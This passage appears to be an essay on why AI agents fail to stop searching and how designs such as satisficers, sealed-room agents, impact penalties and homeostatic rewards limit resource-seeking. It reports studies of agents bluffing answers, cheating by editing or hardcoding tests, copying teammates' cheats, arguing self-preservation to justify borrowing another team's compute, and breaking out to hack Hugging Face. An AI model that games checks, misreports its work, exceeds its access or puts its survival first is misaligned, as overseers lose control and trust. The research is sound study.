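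Suppose the agent aims for a 0.4 chance of success and has time for 1,000 steps. It can achieve any chance from 0 to 0.49998, and it is allowed to test a position because doing so keeps 0.4 within reach. If the test fails, the target drops to about 0.397, because the first step has already contributed its share of the 0.4. The target keeps falling with each failure. After 160 failures, one more step would slightly overshoot the target, so the agent takes it with a probability of about 14% and otherwise stops. The falling target avoids the trouble that a satisficer runs into within 41 steps if it demands a new 0.4 chance after every failure.

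A target of 0.6 is out of reach because the probability that the run exists is only 0.5. The agent would discover this before taking any steps and could report that the request is impossible. As with a satisficer, the designer has to specify that response, or the agent may default to maximising.

Overconfidence does less damage here than in a maximiser. Suppose the run doesn't exist, but the agent gives it a probability of 0.9. The agent would think that 59 steps were enough for a 0.4 chance of success, so it would stop after at most 59 failures.

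The main weakness is that very different plans can have the same expected value. The agent could give up at once with a probability of about 20% and otherwise search as hard as a maximiser, which also gives an expected value of 0.4. In an example from Heitzig's group, an agent asked to restore the average global temperature chooses at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The group therefore wants to add criteria for choosing among plans that meet the target, such as causing little change in the world. Many plans usually meet the target, so the agent can often satisfy these criteria too. In the digit search, the criterion could be to use the fewest computers.

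### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent design that combines a short horizon with physical isolation. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It writes text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. The agent works in episodes with a time limit and tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and the agent gets no reward for the remaining time.

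The agent can affect the outside world only after the door opens, when it can no longer earn reward in that episode, so seizing outside computers would be useless to it. A deadline written into the goal lacks this advantage because it leaves the agent free to seize computers until the deadline passes.

In the digit search, an episode could last a day. The operator asks for a run of 12 sevens, recomputes the digits at any position the agent reports, and enters a reward of 1 if the report is correct. If there is no such run, the agent earns nothing and the operator decides whether to start another episode. The agent may still use all the computing power in the room for the whole day.

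The argument has a gap, because the agent has to learn how its rewards work. It might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored, and that someone could change this number later. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into arranging that after leaving the room. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent prefer explanations of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Their proof rests on these assumptions:

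- The true description of the world is among those the agent considers, and the agent also considers the true behaviour of a human mentor who sometimes acts in its place.
- Any sufficiently accurate description in which the agent's actions affect its reward through the outside world needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

Under these assumptions, the agent eventually uses only descriptions that give it no reason to influence the outside world, with a probability that approaches 1 as the preference for low memory gets stronger. The agent also eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

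The proof has a serious limitation: it guarantees that the agent eventually becomes safe but gives no date by which this happens. The evidence for the memory assumption is indirect. Cohen and colleagues found that among better-than-median programs on a public leaderboard, those for larger simulated environments used more memory. They also acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, which are correct only as far as the operator can check them. This would matter if the agent were searching for a hidden message, but it hardly matters for a run of sevens, which is easy to check.

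The design also doesn't limit the computing needed to choose an action. The agent has to simulate many versions of the entire world, which Cohen and colleagues call "wildly intractable". The design proves that a very capable agent could have no reason to seek power over the outside world, but nobody could build the agent in this form.

### Penalties for impact

An impact penalty charges the agent for changing the world or its own power. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), develops a version called attainable utility preservation. The designer chooses some auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task. Let *V*ᵢ(*a*) be how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal *i* from now on if it first takes action *a*. In one form of the measure, the penalty for *a* is

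*λ* × Σ|*V*ᵢ(*a*) − *V*ᵢ(*nothing*)| / Σ*V*ᵢ(*nothing*),

where *nothing* means doing nothing for one step and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The agent pays for losing abilities as well as for gaining them.

Suppose the agent has time for 100 more steps, and the one auxiliary goal is to compute as many decimals of the square root of 2 as possible by the same deadline. The agent gets one chance to take a second computer, which would double the number of decimals it could compute, so the penalty is *λ*. The second computer would also raise the agent's chance of finding the sevens from 0.317 to 0.433, which is worth 116, so the agent refuses it if *λ* is greater than 116. For 130 sevens, even a very small *λ* is enough to make the agent refuse, because a second computer adds almost nothing to its chance of success.

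The penalty doesn't end the search, however, because testing another position on the agent's own computer leaves its abilities unchanged and so incurs no penalty. Without a deadline, the agent would search forever with the resources it has or, if it found an answer, keep checking it.

The measure has several known failures. In one, the penalty for accepting a second computer nearly disappears if the offer stays open. An agent that does nothing now could still accept a moment later, so *V*ᵢ(*nothing*) is almost as high as *V*ᵢ(*a*).

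Helpers are another loophole, which the researcher Stuart Armstrong has studied in detail. The agent is penalized only for the step in which it builds a helper. After that, the helper keeps working whether or not the agent does anything, so its work doesn't affect the comparison. The helper could seize 1,000 computers and block the agent from using them for anything else. The agent would then be no better at computing the square root of 2, and the measure would show almost no change in its power.

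The comparison also depends on doing nothing being safe, which it isn't for an agent driving a car. A designer could instead compare the world with one in which the agent was never switched on. That would penalize the agent for a helper's later effects, but also for the useful effects of its own work. After collecting its reward for finding the sevens, it would have a reason to stop people from learning about them.

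### Homeostatic rewards

A homeostatic reward is highest when an agent keeps a quantity near a set level, as the body does with its temperature. Too much of the quantity lowers the reward just as too little does, so the agent has less reason to go to extremes.

A designer could limit how many extra computers an agent acquires by subtracting the square of that number from its reward. If the agent has time for 100 steps on each computer, the first extra one adds 116 to its expected reward, the second 42, the third 16 and the fourth 6. The penalty rises by 1, 3, 5 and 7, so the agent takes three extra computers but not the fourth. This works as long as the agent can't tamper with the count.

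In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026), Metoyer tested what happens when an agent can change the quantity directly. Learning programs had to solve small puzzles on a grid. In the main experiment, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Success earned a task reward of up to 1, with faster solutions earning more.

The agent also had three "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each began at 0.5 and grew over time. Metoyer defined the agent's total drive as the sum of the squares of the needs, so it started at 0.75. At each step the agent earned the amount by which its drive fell, or lost the amount by which it rose. Over an episode, these gains and losses add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so no behaviour could earn more than 0.75 from the needs.

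Some agents also had a button that set all three needs to zero. Agents with the button learned to solve the main puzzle in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. On a second puzzle, the results were 0 of 20 with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

The agents fell short of the best strategy for their reward. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each puzzle and found that solving the puzzle always gave more reward than the 0.75 available without solving it. Under the best strategies found, an agent pressed the button once or twice and still reached the goal. The agents with the button collected 93–96% of the maximum discounted reward from their needs, but less than half of the total they could have earned.

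The agents pressed the button in 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the settings, while choosing randomly among the seven actions would give 14%. Their behaviour stayed close to random overall, so it would be an exaggeration to say that they simply learned to press the button. Metoyer's more cautious interpretation is that they failed to learn the task. Even with the reward capped, their episodes in the main puzzle lasted 607 to 635 steps on average, although the typical shortest solution took 17.

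Penalizing button presses increased the number of successful training runs. In one setting, it rose from 1 of 20 with no penalty to 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01 per press, and to all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep pressing at 0.1 and fail the task. The experiments used a standard learning algorithm in simple worlds, so they don't show how a more capable planner would behave. Such a planner might press the button once and then do the task.

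### Helpers and self-modification

An agent that can rewrite itself or build helpers may be able to get around any of these limits. Armstrong's argument about satisficers applies whenever becoming a maximiser would meet the agent's standard. The designs differ in how well they resist this.

MIRI points out that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. Quantilizing can raise the probability of building one, as with any action, by a factor of at most 1/*q* over the base distribution. But building one could have permanent effects, and the risk adds up if the agent faces this choice many times.

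This reply also depends on unlimited helpers being rare in the trusted distribution. They may be common in the digit search, because programmers often write programs that test one position after another until they find the run. Such a program does little harm on the programmer's own computer, but if programmers also often hand such jobs to capable AI agents, a quantilizer that imitates them could easily start a maximiser.

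An exact target, like the upper limit in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, gives an agent some protection against becoming a maximiser. An aspiration-based agent that aims for a 0.4 chance of success would overshoot if it became a maximiser with a 0.5 chance of success. But it could still hit 0.4 by building that maximiser and switching it on with 80% probability. To prevent this, the extra safety criteria have to cover what such helpers do. Heitzig's group also wants people to write the agent's decision procedure directly instead of letting it emerge from training. This makes the procedure easier to check, but an agent that can edit its own code could still change it.

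The agent in the sealed room has no reason to build a helper outside, because the helper couldn't increase the agent's reward for the current episode. But it also has no reason to avoid building one. For example, its report might include a faster search program that lacks a stopping rule, and the operator might run that program on many computers outside the room.

A maximiser with a penalty for resource use has a reason to keep the penalty. It would use its current utility function to judge any plan to delete the penalty, and would reject the plan if its changed self would use too many resources. The same reasoning applies to creating helpers, provided that the penalty covers everything the helpers go on to do. Turner's measure doesn't meet this condition.

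## What present AI systems do when a task cannot be finished

Most AI agents in use today are language models that can call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, read the results and decide what to do next. An agent's owner pays for each token (a fragment of a word) that the model reads or writes, so tokens are a natural measure of *c*. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups gave such agents tasks they could not finish, and found that many carried on too long and others cheated.

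### Tasks with a missing tool

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made tasks impossible by removing tools. They ran three strong models on 2,327 ordinary tasks and identified the tools that every successful run had used. Removing those tools left 1,036 tasks that no agent should be able to complete, such as making a payment without a payment service. Human checkers examined 283 of them and agreed that about 95% were impossible.

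The researchers then told nine models to judge before starting whether each task was feasible, and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't. The table shows five of the nine.

| Model | Continued on impossible tasks | Tokens used when it stopped | Tokens used when it continued and failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
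| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

Across all nine models, failing took between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens as stopping. These cases are easy in one respect, because the agent could have found the problem before taking any steps by comparing the task with its list of tools. Larger models were not reliably better at this. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models made this error less often, but the largest Llama 3.1 model continued more often than the next largest.

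Systems continued on impossible tasks much less often when one model planned the task and another carried it out. The best pair continued on 2.6% of these tasks, while its planner, Qwen3.5-122B, had continued on 57.8% when working alone. Cheng and colleagues suggest that planning exposes a missing tool because the planner has to list what the task needs before work starts. The measure covers only impossible tasks, so a system that refused every task would get the best possible score, 0%.

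Models that continued with an impossible task were often bluffing. In 91 of the 100 cases that Cheng and colleagues checked by hand, the model gave a final answer without using any of the required tools. They suspect that some models had memorised answers from public datasets. They also list how many impossible tasks each model completed correctly, including 223 for GPT-5.5. But these counts equal the number of tasks on which each model continued, and some of those runs must have failed, since the researchers measured how much failed runs wasted. The list probably counts continuations, so it is weak evidence of how often the bluffed answers were correct.

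### Noticing failure too late

An agent has more excuse for continuing when signs of failure emerge only as it works. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied five leading models on a box-pushing puzzle, questions that need several searches, repairs to real software, and a simulated warehouse. In the main procedure, they recorded every step as an agent worked without interruption. They then replayed the recording to the same model, pausing after each turn to ask how much more budget it would need to finish. The model could give a range or say that it could no longer succeed within the budget.

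In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining resource use more often than they overestimated it. On runs that went on to fail, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they warned of failure only in the last fifth. On the search questions, three of the five models never correctly flagged a failing run.

Late warnings still had some value. Ending a run as soon as the model labeled it impossible saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens on failed runs, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on *R*. Suppose that 40 of 100 runs fail, and early stopping saves half the tokens on each but loses three successes. It then saves as many tokens as 20 failed runs use, so it is worthwhile if a success is worth less than the tokens used by about seven failed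 runs. The ideal stopping rule makes the same comparison, but it requires an accurate estimate of the chance of success at every step, and these models' estimates stayed too high for most of the run.

### Useless results and more searches

In experiments reported in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), agents could tell that their searches were failing and continued anyway, so a wrong estimate is not the only cause of poor stopping. Seven agents received questions that they could answer by searching ten short paragraphs. In some trials every search returned an irrelevant paragraph. In others the tool recovered after one, two or three failures, so giving up at once would sometimes have been a mistake. The agents had eight actions, and an unanswered question counted as wrong.

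The researchers asked the agent whether each result was useful, in a copy of the conversation that it never saw again. The agents called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered one. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right, presumably from memory.

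Overestimating the value of further searching doesn't explain this behaviour well. At 595 points, Llama-3.1-8B estimated that answering at once had a better chance of success than continuing, but it answered at only 32 of them. A simpler explanation is that nobody had told the agents about the eight-action limit. Zhang and colleagues therefore stated the limit, displayed a counter and warned that an unanswered question counted as wrong.

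The smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, now answered more questions but mostly waited until the last action to do so. Doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. They made about twice as many calls to the broken tool and got no more answers right. Waiting is reasonable when searches carry no charge, because another result might help and the agent can still answer at the end. But the small models also waited when the prompt set a charge of 0.05 per call and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A fixed budget did limit their actions, but they used nearly all of it.

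Telling the agents to answer after five useless results in a row worked only partly. Enforcing that rule with a program that removed every option except answering worked better. It raised every model's success rate with the broken tool, and doubling the budget did not change when the agents stopped. Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate across all trials, including those where the tool worked or recovered, rose from 50% to 60%. Without such help, only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop even partly on the evidence, which may mean that newer models are improving.

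An earlier experiment found that two agents can keep each other working on a task they are not solving. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A single model, asked for a few moves at a time, used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle had about eight disks, which was too many for it to solve. Two copies taking turns began to struggle at four disks, which need only 15 moves. They rarely broke the rules, but in most trials they moved the disks back and forth without making progress, and their token use stayed high.

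People who set tasks can also fail to notice that the target doesn't exist. The puzzles above were all solvable, but some in the Apple study that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues were re-examining were not. The Apple researchers had asked models to ferry six or more pairs of people across a river in a boat for three, which is impossible under the puzzle's rules, and had counted the failures against the models. Given only solvable versions, Gemini managed 100 pairs with a boat for four.

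### Cheating on impossible tasks

When a task is impossible but a program checks whether the agent has succeeded, the agent can sometimes pass the check without doing the task. In the digit search, for example, it could edit the file of digits so that it contains 12 sevens.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. They took problems from two established benchmarks and changed the automatic tests to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires the function to report that 7 is not prime. An agent that follows the instructions fails that test, but it could cheat by editing the test or adding a line to its own code that gives the wrong answer for 7.

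GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks that involved repairing real software when one test had a wrong value, and in 54% when two tests contradicted each other, although the instructions told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. The rate was only 2.9% on short, self-contained problems with one wrong value. The instructions' wording mattered most on short problems with contradictory tests, where GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with the loosest wording to 1% with the strictest.

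Agents also cheated less when they could flag a task for a human and end the run. On the contradictory software repairs, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%, and that of another OpenAI model, o3, from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The flag works somewhat like a goal that accepts a negative report, because an agent that discovers the task is impossible can report that.

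A year later, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested the same idea in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, using newer models and 20 small tasks, such as checking for palindromes. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions. The agents were told that a task would be accepted when all its tests passed, and that they must not change the test file. Each model made 120 attempts.

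| Model | Attempts with cheating | Cheating attempts that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

In 97% of the cheating attempts, the model recognised the conflict in its written reasoning, and in 34% it described its approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating. Kimi K3 usually told the user what it had done and asked for the test to be corrected. Gemini 3.6 Flash never clearly explained the conflict.

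Ozer and Nti then added a sentence to the instructions saying that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. They found no cheating in 280 further attempts with all seven models. Much of the cheating on these small tasks therefore seems to come from unclear priorities. Unclear priorities are a less convincing explanation for GPT-5's cheating on software repairs a year earlier, because its instructions already put the specification first.

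Repeated failure may make cheating more likely. Among the three models that cheated in the main part of Ozer and Nti's study, telling the agent that it had already failed several times raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while threatening it with shutdown had no effect. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so the result needs replication. But *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes a similar pattern on programming tasks that are hard but possible. The models usually begin with an honest attempt, and once it stalls they look through the project's history for the answer. Search theory would predict this switch, because after enough failures, looking for the answer offers a better chance of success per unit of effort than continuing to work on the problem.

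Cheating also spreads between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that had one faulty test. In the first experiments, which used a version of GPT-5.6, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, and 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had passed. Labelling the cheat as rejected only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the shared record still cheated, perhaps because the record showed them how to pass.

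Claude Opus 5.5 was again an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid warns that the models may rank differently in other settings, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### The mathematical searches of 2026

Companies have also used AI agents to search for proofs that nobody was sure existed, with far larger budgets than any of these experiments. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The proof solved one of seven problems for which a foundation had offered $1 million each. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), the company used 10,000 agents.

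In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's account of how the search began. The company heard rumours on September 1 that two of the prize problems had been solved, so it set agents to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. The agents had the Navier–Stokes proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first of them started, and a computer-checkable version took another 17 hours.

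The rumour matters for the theory of stopping because it raised *p* by giving OpenAI a reason to think that there was something to find. Credit for the result is also in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, says that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached the company.

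The Chinese news item *OpenAI耗时88小时攻克千禧年难题 成本达数百万美元* (3DM, 2026) reports that the search used about 130 billion tokens and that the whole project used nearly 300 billion and cost millions of dollars. The successful search averaged 13 million tokens per agent. The prize would not have covered the cost, so *R* must have included something else, such as reputation or the chance to test a new model.

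The whole effort used 300 billion tokens and solved one prize problem, Navier–Stokes. The successful search used less than half of those tokens, and most of the rest presumably went to the other problems. The total per solved prize problem is therefore 2.3 times the figure for the Navier–Stokes search alone. The Riemann hypothesis was also an open prize problem at the time, but OpenAI announced no proof of it. Alpöge announced one ten weeks later, so the September failure was poor evidence about whether a proof was within reach.

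Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a timeline from October 6, when OpenAI published a related result, to November 16. The cost of the search is unclear. Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge had not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. There is also no public record of when he or the company would have given up.

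The forecasts show how hard it would have been to set a sensible limit. In July, the forecasting site Metaculus pointed to a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement it pointed to around 2035. Mowshowitz notes that such figures lag behind what forecasters actually think. Still, if a proof had an even chance of arriving within nine years and was equally likely to come at any time, the chance of one in any given six weeks would have been just under 1%. A stopping rule based on this estimate could easily have kept Alpöge from starting.

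Having other things to do is the most common limit on a search. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Riemann's 1859 remark that he had put aside the search for a proof after "some fleeting vain attempts" because his immediate work didn't require one.

Failed searches seldom leave such a record. Grey Enlightenment observes that mathematicians get no credit for an unsuccessful approach. Companies also have little reason to publish their failures, so nobody can say how many searches of this size have failed or how long they ran. Because the published searches are mostly successes, large searches look more productive than they are.

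In the Navier–Stokes case, people chose the problems and launched the agents. Alpöge's employer already had enormous computing resources, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to seize computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, unlike Minsky's imagined machine.

### Using resources and seeking them

Present agents often fail to stop when they should, but this is different from seeking resources. An agent that calls a broken search tool eight times wastes resources its owner gave it, while the agent in the classic argument acquires more computers.

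Most of these experiments could not have revealed whether an agent would acquire computers, because the agents had no way of acquiring any, whatever their goal. Zhang and colleagues' agents could only search, look something up or answer. Ozer and Nti ran their agents' code in sealed containers with one processor and no network connection.

The wasteful agents seem to keep going more out of habit than in pursuit of an open-ended goal, so they don't behave like maximisers either. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran out of actions on questions that it could often have answered correctly, and the two copies of Gemini moved disks back and forth.

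Ozer and Nti gave seven models written dilemmas, in some of which the agent could finish its work by quietly using computing capacity that another team had reserved. Others offered shortcuts such as marking a failed test as skipped. Answering as themselves, the models chose a shortcut in 1 of 700 dilemmas. When the prompt told them to adopt human impulses such as stress and a drive for self-preservation, they did so in 64 of 700. DeepSeek V4 Pro defended borrowing the other team's capacity by arguing that a one-day delay was minor compared with its own survival.

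Models' answers to these dilemmas are weak evidence of what they would do as agents. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every shortcut in 200 dilemmas but cheated in 103 of 120 programming attempts. The few models that accepted shortcuts did so mainly when asked to imagine being human, which may reflect their skill at role-play more than their goals.

Ozer and Nti report that in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test reached the public internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to improve their scores. The agents went beyond the access they had been given in order to reach a measured goal, which is much closer to instrumental convergence than a wasted search is. But their account doesn't show the agents gathering computers or money for later use, or to keep a hopeless search going.

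The incident shows that limits on an agent's resources can fail when its goal gives it a reason to get past them. An agent that persists with a task and uses up its budget wastes the money of whoever is paying for it, but one that was also willing to break into other systems would be much more dangerous. Researchers have so far found these two tendencies mostly in separate studies.

### How training could produce open-ended goals

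If present agents mostly lack open-ended goals, future ones would have to get them from somewhere. In February 2026 Jemal Young put this question to readers of LessWrong in *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*

Young suggested three possible sources. Developers might train models on tasks that have no natural end. They might also use a reward that accumulates indefinitely, with no penalty for time. A known example is a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. Finally, training on ordinary, limited tasks might happen to produce a model with an open-ended goal of its own. Young considered this last source very unlikely because such a goal would have to work better in training than simpler habits and persist despite any penalty for wasted computation.

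The digit search suggests that the last route depends less on chance than this. Suppose developers train a program on strings of digits in which a run of sevens always starts within the first 10,000 positions. One version searches until it finds the run, and another gives up after 10,000 positions. Both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either. They differ only if they are later given a string with no such run, where the first version keeps searching past position 10,000.

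Adding such strings to the training would not be enough alone. If neither a failed search nor an honest report of failure is rewarded, and steps carry no penalty, the two versions still receive the same reward. The developers would have to reward the report or penalize steps. Cheng and colleagues criticize existing tests of agents for mostly rewarding persistence and success and giving little attention to whether an agent knows when to stop.

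Young was also sceptical of the argument from over-verification, writing that current models behave like satisficers and don't try to remove every doubt. The experiments support this as far as finished tasks go, since some models answered without using the required tools.

One commenter pointed out that a goal such as "be helpful" has no stopping point. Young answered that models trained to be helpful "stop just fine". This is fair for ordinary requests but not always for hopeless ones, since some agents kept calling a broken search tool. Another commenter argued that models stop because they lose track of long tasks, and that more capable models with the same values would behave like maximisers. If that is right, researchers can learn little about the danger from experiments on current models.

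Another answer in the discussion was that models learn from human writing, which is full of people who want to acquire resources, and a model playing such a person could try to acquire them too. The simplest answer was that someone will tell a capable system to take open-ended action and make the world much better, and the system will do its best. This seems the most likely route, since it requires no accident in training. In September, OpenAI had already instructed its agents to solve famous problems that might have had no solution within reach, and only people decided how long the agents should try.

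Developers can also train models to recognise when they should stop. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good estimates, and its accuracy in judging whether a task was still feasible rose from 25.5% to about 90%. They took this as a sign that the model already had the ability and training only drew it out. Predicting how many more resources a task would need was harder. Even after further training with rewards, the true figure fell within the model's predicted range only 47% of the time.
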